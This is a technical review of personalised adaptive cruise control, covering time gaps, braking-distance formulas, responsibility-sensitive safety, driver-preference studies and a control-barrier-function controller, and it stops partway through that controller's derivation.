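# Personalised cruise control and the minimum safe gap: matching a driver's following distance while staying safe

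## Time gaps, braking distances and what a minimum gap can guarantee

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at the speed the driver has set and slows it when necessary to keep a chosen gap to the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead in the same lane. Radar, lidar or cameras measure that vehicle's distance and speed. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international performance standard for ACC, the controller switches automatically between holding the set speed and keeping the gap, depending on which requires the lower speed. The driver still has to watch the road, and takes over by pressing a pedal.

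Drivers usually pick the gap from a short menu. *Resuming manual control or not?* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017) studied a BMW 5 Series whose four settings kept it 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 seconds behind the lead vehicle. Its cruise control could accelerate or brake at no more than 3 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop. *EditFollower* (2024), a paper on car-following models with adjustable aggressiveness, describes the typical menu as long, medium and short, although drivers have individual preferences.

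A driver who finds the gap too long can press the accelerator, and one who finds it too short can brake or switch the system off. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) treats these pedal presses as requests for a shorter or longer gap. Zhao, Liao and colleagues expect a system that ignores drivers' preferences to cause discomfort, lose their trust and go unused. When Hyundai Motor Group announced a cruise control that learns from its driver, the expected benefits were a more natural feel and less reluctance to use the system, according to I-CAR's *Hyundai To Incorporate Smart Cruise Control In Future Vehicles* (2019), a news item for collision repairers. The gains in safety and road capacity that engineers hope for arise only if drivers are comfortable using adaptive cruise control, according to the US Federal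 Highway Administration's *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (2022).

It is less clear how much of the overriding is about the gap. Varotto and colleagues had 23 BMW employees drive 35.5 km of motorway near Munich at peak hours. Excluding lane changes, the system was on with a leader in radar view for 23,568 seconds. Drivers switched it off 55 times and overrode it with the accelerator 106 times, or about one intervention every two and a half minutes. About 76% of the accelerator presses came while the car was slowing down, which is consistent with drivers thinking it was dropping back too far. The switch-offs fit less well with a gap set too short. In 86% of them the actual gap was still longer than the selected one, and in 80% the car was travelling faster than its leader. Those drivers may have disliked how the car approached its leader, or doubted that it would brake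 in time, without minding the selected gap.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Porsche and three universities, cites an earlier road study in which drivers intervened most often in free driving, with no car ahead to follow, to change the speed in curves or at new speed limits. A personalised gap can therefore remove only some of the interventions. Researchers also disagree on whether drivers want a car to copy their driving at all.

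The Federal Highway Administration notes that, even at its shortest setting, ACC usually keeps a gap at least as long as the one people keep when driving manually. A controller that learns from manual driving may therefore learn to follow more closely than the factory settings allow, so its designer has to decide the shortest gap that is safe.

### Time gap and time to collision

The distance gap is the length of clear road between the car's front bumper and the lead vehicle's rear bumper. The time gap is that distance divided by the car's own speed:

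time gap = d / v

The time gap, which many papers call headway, is the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the following car's speed. A time gap of 1.1 seconds is about 12 m at 25 mph (40 km/h) and about 30 m at 60 mph (97 km/h). Cruise controls use time gaps because a single setting gives a longer following distance at higher speeds. The lead vehicle's speed doesn't affect the calculation, so a car travelling at 60 mph and 30 m behind has the same time gap whether the lead vehicle is keeping pace or has nearly stopped.

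Time to collision brings in that speed. It is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds:

time to collision = d / (v − v_lead)

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 m behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s, has a time to collision of three seconds. As the difference between the two speeds shrinks towards zero, the time to collision grows without limit. At equal speeds it is infinite whatever the gap, because two cars that keep the same speed never meet.

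Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with only 10 m between them. The time gap is a third of a second, and the time to collision is infinite because their speeds are equal. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s², and the follower takes one second to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s², the cars collide 1.8 seconds after the leader starts braking, at a closing speed of nearly 9 m/s (31 km/h). Some researchers prefer the inverse of time to collision, (v − v_lead)/d, which appears as a risk measure in *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026). This avoids dividing by zero, but at equal speeds it gives zero, the value for no risk, even though the gap is only 10 m.

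Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, analysed 745,540 video frames of one vehicle following another, taken from aerial recordings of an expressway in Nanjing. In 51.2% of the frames the follower was no faster than its leader, so the time to collision was infinite. Laughter calculated what would happen if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower kept its current acceleration for one second before braking equally hard. The vehicles would have collided in 7.6% of the frames with infinite time to collision and in 14.7% of all frames. These percentages depend on the assumed braking. The frames also come from only about a thousand vehicles filmed 24 times a second, so the percentages describe time spent too close rather than the share of drivers who follow too closely. They are still a good reason not to judge a personalised cruise control by time to collision alone,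 since it is built to follow steadily.

### How much distance braking takes

A minimum gap needs a scenario to protect against, and the usual one is a leader that brakes hard to a standstill. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The leader therefore travels v_lead²/(2b_lead) before it stops. The follower covers v·r during its response time r, at unchanged speed, and then v²/(2b) under braking. To stop without touching the leader it needs a starting gap at least as large as the difference:

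d = v·r + v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is one second, and both brake equally hard. Their braking distances cancel, so d is 30 m, a time gap of 1.0 second. The distances cancel at any speed and braking rate, as long as both are the same for the two cars. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) gives the general result that, with equal braking, the minimum time gap equals the response time.

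Assuming equal braking is optimistic. The leader may have better tyres, or its driver may brake hard while the cruise control behind brakes moderately. At 30 m/s, with own braking of 5 m/s² and lead braking of 7 m/s², the follower needs 30 + 90 − 64 = 56 m, or 1.9 seconds. That is 26 m more than with equal braking, and this extra distance grows with the square of the speed. At 15 m/s the same assumptions give 21 m, or 1.4 seconds. A driver who settles on 1.4 seconds in town and keeps that setting on the motorway will be 13 m short of the gap needed at 30 m/s.

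The formula compares the positions of the two cars after both have stopped, which is when they are closest only if the follower brakes no harder than the leader. If the rates are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 7 m/s² and the leader at 5 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of 4.3 m. But the follower closes 2.5 m during its one-second delay and another 6.25 m before its speed falls to the leader's, so it needs 8.75 m. The gap then widens again, so a check of the final positions would miss the crash. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios for self-driving cars, gives the exact boundary for a follower with no response delay as the larger of two bounds, one from the moment of equal speeds and one from the final stop. An engineer who shortens a car's minimum gap because it has excellent brakes needs this correction.

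### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The best-known rule of this type comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye. They call it responsibility-sensitive safety, because it is meant to put into mathematics the legal duty to take reasonable care. It covers lane changes, junctions and pedestrians too, but the part for following adds just one thing to the braking formula. At the instant the leader brakes, the follower may be speeding up, and it may go on doing so until it responds. If a is the greatest acceleration it could apply in that time, the minimum distance becomes:

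d_min = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

or zero where this comes out negative. Here b is the weakest braking the follower will apply and b_lead the strongest braking it expects from the leader.

A minimum distance alone cannot prevent a collision, so the rule also prescribes how the car must respond when the gap falls below d_min. During the response time, the car may still accelerate at up to a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is too short. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, so the gap must become unsafe before any collision can occur. From that moment, the prescribed response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The same argument applies each time the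 gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the rule for travel along a lane, written in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

The guarantee covers only leaders that behave as assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader brakes harder than b_lead, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. Raising b_lead makes such cases rarer but lengthens the gaps. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every leader as if it were standing still, which would stop traffic from flowing normally, so they want regulators to set the values. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a method that uses an AI model to judge the driving conditions, caps the follower's assumed braking at what the road's friction allows and adds distance when visibility is poor.

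The table starts from the 56 m case above (both cars at 30 m/s, response time one second, own braking 5 m/s², lead braking 7 m/s²) and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Minimum gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of 0.5 s | 41 m | 1.4 s |
| Follower accelerates at 3 m/s² until it responds | 76 m | 2.5 s |
| Follower brakes at 3.9 m/s² (friction coefficient 0.4) | 80 m | 2.7 s |
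| Leader travels at 20 m/s | 91 m | 3.0 s |
| Follower brakes at 3 m/s² | 116 m | 3.9 s |
| Leader stops instantly | 120 m | 4.0 s |

A faster computer shortens the minimum gap by 15 m, while weaker brakes lengthen it by up to four times as much. The friction row overstates the minimum gap if the leader is on the same slippery road, because when both cars brake equally the gap returns to 30 m, however slippery the road is.

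The row for braking at 3 m/s² is the most relevant to cars on sale, because 3 m/s² was the limit of the BMW's cruise control in Munich. None of its four settings comes near 3.9 seconds. With a one-second response, the system on its own could stop behind a leader that braked at up to 3 m/s² on the shortest setting, and at up to about 3.9 m/s² on the longest. If the leader braked harder, the driver or a separate emergency brake had to respond. The settings in such a car are therefore comfortable distances for ordinary traffic, and calling the shortest one a safe gap assumes that somebody is watching the road.

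Official values also leave room for judgement. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out a safety model with parameters from UN Regulation 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping. The parameters are a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, a standstill distance of 2 m, the lead car braking at 7 m/s², and the following car braking at 4 m/s² for comfort or 6 m/s² at most. At 30 m/s, the braking formula gives a minimum gap of 73 m with comfortable braking and 35 m with maximum braking. Most drivers' preferred motorway gaps could count as safe or unsafe depending on which braking value a designer picks.

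### Where a preference can meet a minimum gap

A controller can apply the minimum gap as a hard constraint or as a soft penalty. A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted command must satisfy, even if the ride becomes less comfortable or less like the driver's own style. A soft penalty makes unsafe states score worse in the controller's objective, but a large enough improvement elsewhere in the objective can outweigh it.

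A small example shows how a penalty differs from a hard constraint. Suppose a driver prefers a time gap of 0.8 seconds on a road where the minimum is 1.9. The controller picks the time gap T with the lowest total cost, which is (T − 0.8)² for departing from the preference plus a penalty of w·(1.9 − T) when T is below the minimum. The best choice is T = 0.8 + w/2, up to 1.9. With a weight w of 1, the car follows at 1.3 seconds. With a weight of 2.2, it follows at 1.9, just as it would under a hard constraint. But for a driver who prefers 0.5 seconds, the same weight of 2.2 gives a gap of only 1.6 seconds, while a hard constraint would still give 1.9. If the designer squares the shortfall in the penalty, no finite weight brings the gap all the way up to the minimum for either driver.

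Neither device changes anything for a driver who prefers a 2.2-second gap. Engineers call a constraint binding when it changes the command because the preferred command would have violated it. An experiment in which the minimum gap never binds cannot show whether the controller enforces that minimum when a driver prefers a shorter gap.

A hard constraint on the gap can be impossible to satisfy. If another car cuts in 20 m ahead at 30 m/s, no command can immediately restore a 56 m gap, so a controller required to keep that gap at every instant would have no permitted command. Responsibility-sensitive safety avoids this by constraining acceleration instead. Each nearby vehicle sets a cap on the car's acceleration, and the car can always keep to the lowest cap. A car that cuts in too close can still cause a crash, but a separate rule against reckless cutting in makes the other driver responsible.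 The ISO requirement is looser. The shortest gap a driver can select must be at least 0.8 seconds, but the matching minimum distance applies only in steady following. The car may temporarily come closer while speeds are changing, which is also when a rear-end collision is most likely to develop.

In a personalised controller, the preference and the minimum gap can meet in four places:

- The data learned from. Designers can fit a driver model, a function that predicts the acceleration one driver would choose, to recordings of safe following only. The model may still choose too short a gap in a situation that the recordings do not contain.
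- The target gap. Zhao and colleagues learn a preferred gap for every speed and then clamp it between a fixed shortest and longest time gap, which they take from drivers' minimum reaction time and carmakers' experience. The clamp limits what the controller aims for, and the actual gap can still dip below it when the leader brakes.
- The weights of the objective. Here the minimum is a soft penalty, and the outcome depends on how its weight compares with the weight on the driver's wishes.
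- A filter on the final command. A safety filter receives the acceleration that the personalised controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the car in a safe set of states. It can enforce a hard constraint on any controller, including a learned one that nobody can fully inspect, as long as its assumptions about braking and response time hold.

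## What gap drivers choose, and whether they want a car to copy it

A driver's preferred gap depends on how researchers measure it. They can record the gap the driver keeps when driving manually, ask for the closest gap that still feels safe, note which cruise control setting the driver selects, or have the driver ride at a given gap and rate it. The results range from 0.6 seconds to more than two seconds, and a personalised cruise control would learn a different gap from each method.

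### Comfortable and minimally safe gaps

In its 2022 road study, the Federal Highway Administration used three of these methods on the same 24 drivers. The drivers followed a lead car around Washington, DC, at nine target speeds from 25 to 65 mph (40 to 105 km/h), once by hand and once with ACC at its shortest setting. At each speed on the manual drive, the experimenters twice recorded the gap the driver was keeping, as a measure of the comfortable gap, and twice asked the driver to close up briefly to the shortest gap that felt safe. With ACC on, the drivers rated the gap about once a minute on a five-point scale from extremely too close to extremely too far.

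The comfortable gaps averaged only 0.39 seconds longer than the minimally safe ones, or 0.35 seconds excluding gaps longer than three seconds. This time difference was about the same at all speeds, so the difference in distance was about 4 m at 25 mph and 10 to 11 m at 65 mph.

The gap these drivers considered minimally safe leaves little room for error. At 40 mph (64 km/h) and above, the ACC kept a gap of about 1.4 seconds, and the gaps drivers found comfortable when driving by hand were similar. The minimally safe gap was therefore probably just over one second. By the braking formula, a driver at 30 m/s who responds in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in time from a 1.4-second gap if the leader brakes at up to 5.8 m/s². From a 1.05-second gap, the limit is 5.1 m/s². A personalised controller that used the driver's own minimum as its safety limit would rely on the leader braking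 no harder than the car itself.

Below 40 mph, the ACC kept a distance of about 24 m regardless of speed, which is a time gap of 2.1 seconds at 25 mph. The Federal Highway Administration interprets this as a minimum that the manufacturer built in. When the drivers controlled the speed themselves, they followed more closely on average at 25 and 30 mph, but most still rated the ACC's gap comfortable. This is limited evidence that a minimum gap can override drivers' preferences without annoying them.

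Across all speeds, drivers judged the ACC's gap comfortable in 73% of the 804 ratings, too far in 17% and too close in 10%. Satisfaction was lowest at 45 mph (72 km/h), where 56% found the gap comfortable. Nearly a third found it too far and 15% found the same gap too close, so no single factory setting could have pleased both of these groups.

On faster roads, drivers who disliked the ACC's gap mostly called it too long, yet when driving manually the group as a whole kept slightly longer gaps than the ACC did. The Federal Highway Administration concludes that drivers' opinions about gaps may not match their behaviour. It is also possible that a minority wanted to be closer while the average driver stayed further back. This car does not fit the general observation that ACC at its shortest setting follows no closer than people do. A controller that copied its drivers' manual gaps would have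 followed a little further back on fast roads and closer in town.

An earlier simulator experiment, the Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017), found a much larger difference between comfortable and close following. Cooperative ACC adds radio links between cars so they can brake almost together and follow more closely. Before trying it, 98 drivers followed a simulated car by hand at 55 to 70 mph (89 to 113 km/h), first at their normal distance and then at "the minimum distance that you might ever follow another car". The median comfortable gap was 1.8 to 2.2 seconds, depending on the stretch of the drive. The median closest gap was 0.83 seconds, about a second less.

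The simulator study's instructions probably explain much of its disagreement with the road study. The experimenters told drivers to imagine that they were in a hurry or trying to change lanes on a busy road. Those drivers showed how close they would follow under pressure and with no risk of injury, while the drivers on real roads showed what they considered safe. A controller that sets its lower limit from the shortest gaps in a driver's history would be basing that limit on times when the driver was in a hurry.

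The share of drivers who prefer a gap of less than one second depends just as much on what they are asked. In the simulator, at least three quarters kept a comfortable gap of 1.5 seconds or more at every speed. When they drove as close as they ever would, 57 of the 93 with usable data averaged less than 0.91 seconds. The Federal Highway Administration also cites a road test of cooperative ACC in which drivers set the gap to 0.6 or 0.7 seconds for 80% of the time they spent following. For ordinary driving, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) puts the usual human time gap at one to two seconds. Only a minority of drivers therefore seem to prefer gaps under one second when driving manually, but many people accept them from a system that offers them.

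### A staged emergency at 0.6 and 1.1 seconds

Drivers who like short gaps might be better at handling them. If so, a car could safely let them follow more closely than other people. The simulator experiment tested this by dividing drivers by whether their gap on the close drive was below or above 0.91 seconds. The Federal Highway Administration calls that gap their preferred gap, although it was the closest they would ever follow. Each driver then used cooperative ACC at 70 mph with a gap of either 0.6 or 1.1 seconds, so that some rode at a gap like their own and others at a very different one.

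After about 20 minutes, another vehicle sped down a ramp, pulled in front of the line of cars and crashed. The first car in the line braked at 9.75 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the cars behind it, including the participant's, began to brake automatically at 3.9 m/s². From 70 mph, a car braking at that rate needs about 126 m to stop, while the first car needed about 50 m. The drivers had to step in to avoid a collision, and most failed.

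| Closest gap by hand | Crashed with ACC at 0.6 s | Crashed with ACC at 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.91 s | 20 of 27 (74%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Over 0.91 s | 15 of 17 (88%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| All drivers | 35 of 44 (80%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |

Drivers with an ACC gap of 0.6 seconds crashed significantly more often than drivers with a gap about half a second longer (p = 0.038), even though they were more alert. They pressed the brake 2.8 seconds after the other vehicle entered the traffic, compared with 4.9 seconds for drivers at the longer gap. They had also been more likely to hold a foot over the brake pedal earlier in the drive, when a car merged harmlessly in front of them.

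Drivers who followed closely by hand crashed about as often as the others (68% of cases against 72%, a difference well within chance). They were also just as likely to hover over the brake when the car merged. Once they began to brake, they took longer to reach full pressure (2.05 seconds against 1.28), though this difference was not quite statistically significant. The Federal Highway Administration infers that cooperative systems could use one gap for all drivers, or a set of gaps based on the vehicle's physics.

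The sample was too small to show whether a preference for short gaps affects how often drivers crash. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 23 percentage points fewer crashes among the close followers to 15 points more. But nothing in the results suggests that drivers who prefer short gaps are better at avoiding crashes when following closely, so designers have no reason from these results to lower the minimum gap for drivers who ask.

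These figures are the chance of a crash once an emergency has begun. The risk per mile also depends on how often the car ahead brakes that hard, which a staged event cannot measure. The experiment was also severe enough that three in five drivers crashed even at a gap of 1.1 seconds, which many production systems offer.

### What drivers select when they own the choice

A single test drive cannot show which gap drivers settle on after weeks of use. *Learning Driver's Behavior to Improve Adaptive Cruise Control* (Rosenfeld, Bareket and colleagues, 2012) used records from a US field test in which 96 drivers each had a test car for four weeks. In the first week the cruise control only held the set speed. In the other three it also kept a gap, which the driver could choose from six settings. The car started on setting 6, which remained the most common choice but accounted for only 27% of the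 cases, so most drivers did not just keep the default.

Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to predict the setting so that a car could choose a suitable gap for a new driver. They trained decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of branching questions. Using speed, distance, road type, weather and traffic, the trees predicted the right setting in less than 37% of cases. Adding the driver's age, sex, income and education raised the accuracy to more than 66%. Also adding a driver type from earlier work raised it to nearly 70%. In that classification, "hunters" drive fast and close, "gliders" stay further back, and "followers" go with the traffic. With the driver type but not the demographic details, the accuracy was only 46%.

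That is a strong result if it holds for new drivers, but there is some reason to doubt it. Three age groups, two sexes, three income levels and three levels of education make 54 combinations, for only 96 drivers. Many combinations would contain just one or two people, so a tree could identify individuals and reproduce their usual setting. Only a test on drivers left out of the training data would rule this out, and Rosenfeld and colleagues do not describe one. The engineers working with them judged the full tree, with 1,313 leaves and branches, to be overfitted, meaning too closely tailored to its training data, and preferred a version with 50, which was right about 62% of the time. The low score for traffic and road data is more informative. Knowing the situation helps much less than knowing who is driving, which supports personalisation even if the 70% is too high.

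In the same records, when drivers switched the system off depended more on how quickly the ACC slowed the car than on who was driving, which surprised the researchers. Most switch-offs in the Munich road test also came while the car was closing in on its leader. *ACC target performance setting via NDS big data analysis* (Pizzigoni, 2019), a Delft thesis, found a related problem when the leader speeds up. It used about 580,000 km of everyday driving by 35 people to model how drivers accelerate behind a leader that pulls away. An existing ACC system accelerated much more gently than these drivers, especially from a standstill, and the difference varied with speed. Pizzigoni suspects that this inconsistency bothers customers more than the gentle acceleration does. A driver who presses the accelerator in such a car may be content with the selected gap and only want the car to return to it sooner.

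Whether ACC makes people follow more or less closely depends largely on the gap settings it offers. The US road safety agency NHTSA reports a field test, apparently the one that supplied the data for the decision trees, in which gaps of under one second were markedly less common with ACC. Drivers also overtook less. They may not have wanted longer gaps, though. A car whose shortest setting is 1.0 second, like the BMW in Munich, cannot hold a steady gap of 0.7 seconds even if its driver would prefer one. When cooperative ACC offered 0.6 and 0.7 seconds, drivers used those settings most of the time. The Federal Highway Administration cites an experiment with three gap settings in which drivers chose the shortest more often on highways than on other roads.

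Recent field experiments raise a further doubt about the shortest settings. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that they found ACC takes about as long to respond as a human driver, and often longer than the time gap it is meant to keep. Drivers have no way of seeing this delay when they choose a setting. A car that follows at 1.0 seconds but takes 1.5 seconds to respond could hit even a leader with the same brakes, unless it reacts faster in an emergency than in ordinary following.

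### Do drivers want their own style?

Instead of offering a menu of gap settings, a car could copy the gap its driver keeps when driving manually. Most research on personalised ACC takes this approach. Schwager and colleagues point out that these researchers usually score a controller by how closely it reproduces recorded driving, without asking whether the driver likes the result. They prefer to learn from the driver's overrides while the system is on.

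Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested with 15 students the assumption that drivers want a car to copy their driving. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated course. In a second session, the student sat as a passenger while the car drove parts of the course in four styles: the student's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The experimenters did not tell students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles in the steering so that nobody would recognise it. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

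The researchers combined measures such as time gap, distance when changing lanes and speed in turns into a defensiveness score to compare the styles. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of them failed to identify their own style, but 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was theirs. Their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

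The evidence on following gaps is weaker than that headline result. Only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference between own and preferred style: a left turn at a junction, and a slow car blocking the lane while faster traffic approached in the next one. In a third task, where the leader slowed and the student had to change lanes and merge back, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Several students had left more room than even the defensive car did, so every alternative to their own style had a smaller gap. One student complained that the car left too much room, without realising that it was replaying the student's own driving. The overall result is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis counts about 60 choices from 15 people as independent.

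*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) used a better simulator, mounted on a moving platform, and a more flexible way of copying people. The researchers trained a neural network on ten minutes of driving from each of 30 people to represent a driver's style as three numbers. One direction in that three-dimensional space corresponded to how aggressive people said they were. The researchers then copied the styles of 24 new drivers and made more aggressive and more cautious versions of each copy. More than 20% of these drivers preferred the more aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the more cautious one.

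People who scored high on conscientiousness tended to prefer the cautious car. Those who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive car as more competent and trustworthy, contrary to earlier findings that aggressive drivers want a calmer car. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested many correlations on few people. The copies matched the drivers' speed with 94% accuracy but their time gap with only 80%, so some people may have disliked their copy because it kept a different gap than they did.

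In the same experiment, the smallest distance that drivers left to the car ahead did not correlate significantly with their position on the aggression scale. In light traffic on a two-lane carriageway, an aggressive driver could overtake instead of following closely. Aggressive drivers went faster, changed lanes more often and had shorter time gaps when they changed lanes. This matters for any cruise control that shortens the gap when a driver asks for "sportier" driving, because the driver may only want the car to overtake sooner.

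In the largest road experiment, reported in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove out along German motorways in their normal way, then drove back, still by hand, as they would like an automated car to drive. The researchers scored each half from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, time spent above the limit, median time gap and the share of time spent at gaps below one second. The averages were 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the desired style, with no significant difference. By this measure, these drivers wanted a car that drives as they do.

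The participants then rode the same route as passengers in a car that they took to be automated. A safety driver sat at the wheel while assistance systems did about three quarters of the driving. The car kept to speed limits, followed at one to two seconds and scored only 0.18. Asked afterwards which style they would choose, 26 of the 42 included this defensive one, alone or among others. Basu and colleagues had warned that people may be unable to demonstrate the driving they want. That would explain why the employees drove as usual when they drove themselves, and could recognise a calmer style as acceptable only after experiencing it as passengers.

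The ratings during the ride were less favourable to the defensive car. People whose own driving resembled the car's gave it an average comfort score of 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who normally drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. The two groups felt equally safe. The comfort difference is small, and the groups probably differed in more than their driving, but it suggests that a very cautious car is somewhat less comfortable for aggressive drivers without making them feel safer.

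People seem to choose a longer gap when they can adjust an automated car than they keep when driving themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove a motorway by hand in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center, then tuned an automated car on a touchscreen until they found its driving comfortable. The tuned car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed nearer the centre of the lane and left a longer time gap. This held for both cautious and aggressive drivers.

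Some of that change probably came from the automation, since a computer steers smoothly down the middle of the lane whether or not the passenger asks for it. Shah and colleagues also describe people's automated preferences as often the inverse of their manual style, because a similarity measure was negative for most participants. If the researchers put manual and automated drives on one common scale before comparing them, a shift shared by all participants would be enough to produce negative values. The longer gaps are more convincing evidence of what people prefer, because participants had some control over the time gap through the touchscreen, but the sample is tiny and everyone drove manually first.

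Studies of other manoeuvres also disagree. *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) tested overtaking in a simulator and found that participants preferred their own style, according to a summary by Vasile and colleagues. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 people compared their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own, though not in every situation, and the great majority also liked certain typical styles. For steering and lane position, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) found that most participants favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred their own. Trust may account for part of the disagreement. In Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, people who trusted self-driving cars were the ones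 who wanted the cars to drive like them.

Most of these experiments made the participant a passenger in a fully automated car. An ACC user still steers and watches the road, so may judge a gap more as a driver would. With that reservation, the evidence favours using a driver's manual gap as a first guess and expecting many people to want a longer one. For them, following their preference also helps keep the gap above the minimum. The minimum matters for the fifth or so who want the car to drive more aggressively than they do, and for anyone whose manual gap is already too short.

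### Whether the car shapes the preference it learns

Cruise control may also change the gap a driver prefers. People who ride at a short gap for weeks may get used to it and follow more closely when they next drive by hand. A controller that learns from manual driving would then learn partly from its own effect on the driver.

A car that copied its driver perfectly would cause no such drift, since it would keep the gap the driver was used to. Drift starts if the learned gap is slightly too short, perhaps because the recordings include some hurried journeys. Suppose a driver keeps 1.6 seconds by hand, the car always learns a gap 0.1 seconds shorter than the driver's, and the driver's habit moves halfway to the car's gap before the next update. Each round then shortens the manual gap by 0.05 seconds. After ten rounds it is 1.1 seconds, which neither the driver nor the designer chose. With a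 minimum of 1.2 seconds, the car and the driver would both settle at 1.2, even if the driver had been happy at 1.6.

Drivers' gaps do seem to respond to automation. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites several studies in which people followed an automated car more closely than one driven by a human. One of them attributed this to drivers taking advantage of the automated car's defensive behaviour. These drivers were adjusting to the car ahead, which does not show that people carry over a habit from their own cruise control. Trust could also change what people accept. Participants in the German motorway experiment trusted automated systems slightly more after their ride, and *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* suggests that people can become comfortable with more aggressive driving as their trust grows.

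To measure carry-over, researchers need manual driving from before and after a spell at a short gap. The simulator experiment with gaps of 0.6 and 1.1 seconds recorded manual driving only before the automated drive. In the Washington road study, some drivers used ACC before driving by hand, but the published gap curves combine them with those who drove by hand first. The ACC's gap was also too similar to their usual one to reveal much. The four-week field test had a better design because it included a week of driving before gap control became available. Comparing each driver's manual gaps in that week with those in later weeks could show whether the chosen setting had changed how closely they followed when driving by hand. A carmaker could run the same check on a personalised system if it kept the recordings from before the driver first switched it on.

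## A cruise controller that puts the minimum gap above every other goal

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, designed a cruise controller that slows the car below the driver's set speed as much as needed to keep the minimum gap. It uses a control barrier function, which converts the minimum gap into a limit on the car's acceleration at each moment.

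The controller's minimum gap comes from a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h, which is a time gap of 1.8 seconds.

### From a minimum gap to an acceleration limit

Let D be the distance to the lead vehicle, v the car's own speed and T the minimum time gap. The distance the car has to spare is

h = D − T·v

and the safe set consists of all states in which h is zero or more. With a minimum of 1.0 second, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) 45 m behind its leader has 15 m to spare.

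Some earlier barrier methods required that h never fall, which would stop a car 150 m behind its leader from ever closing up. Ames and colleagues let h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In 2014 they used a logarithm of h that grows without limit at the edge of the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, also give a simpler condition:

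dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

When the constant γ is 0.5 per second, a car whose gap exceeds the minimum by 20 m may lose at most 10 m of that margin per second, and a car with a 2 m margin may lose at most 1 m per second. Even at the maximum rate, the margin h decays exponentially and never becomes negative.

The distance D changes at the rate v_lead − v, and the speed v changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. So dh/dt equals v_lead − v − T·a, and the condition becomes

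a ≤ (v_lead − v + γ(D − T·v)) / T

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m behind its leader, with a minimum gap of 1.0 second. The gap is exactly at the minimum, so the term with γ is zero. If the leader is also travelling at 30 m/s, the acceleration limit is 0, and a controller that would otherwise accelerate at 0.5 m/s² has to hold its speed. If the leader is travelling at 28 m/s, the limit is −2 m/s², which is moderate braking. If the leader is travelling at 20 m/s, the limit is −10 m/s², a deceleration slightly greater than the acceleration of gravity.

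To choose a command, the controller repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Leaving aside air and rolling resistance, it looks for the acceleration a and the relaxation δ that minimise a² + p·δ², where p is a weight. The acceleration must respect the limit above. The squared speed error must also shrink at a set rate c, except that δ allows some shortfall:

d/dt (v − v_set)² ≤ −c·(v − v_set)² + δ

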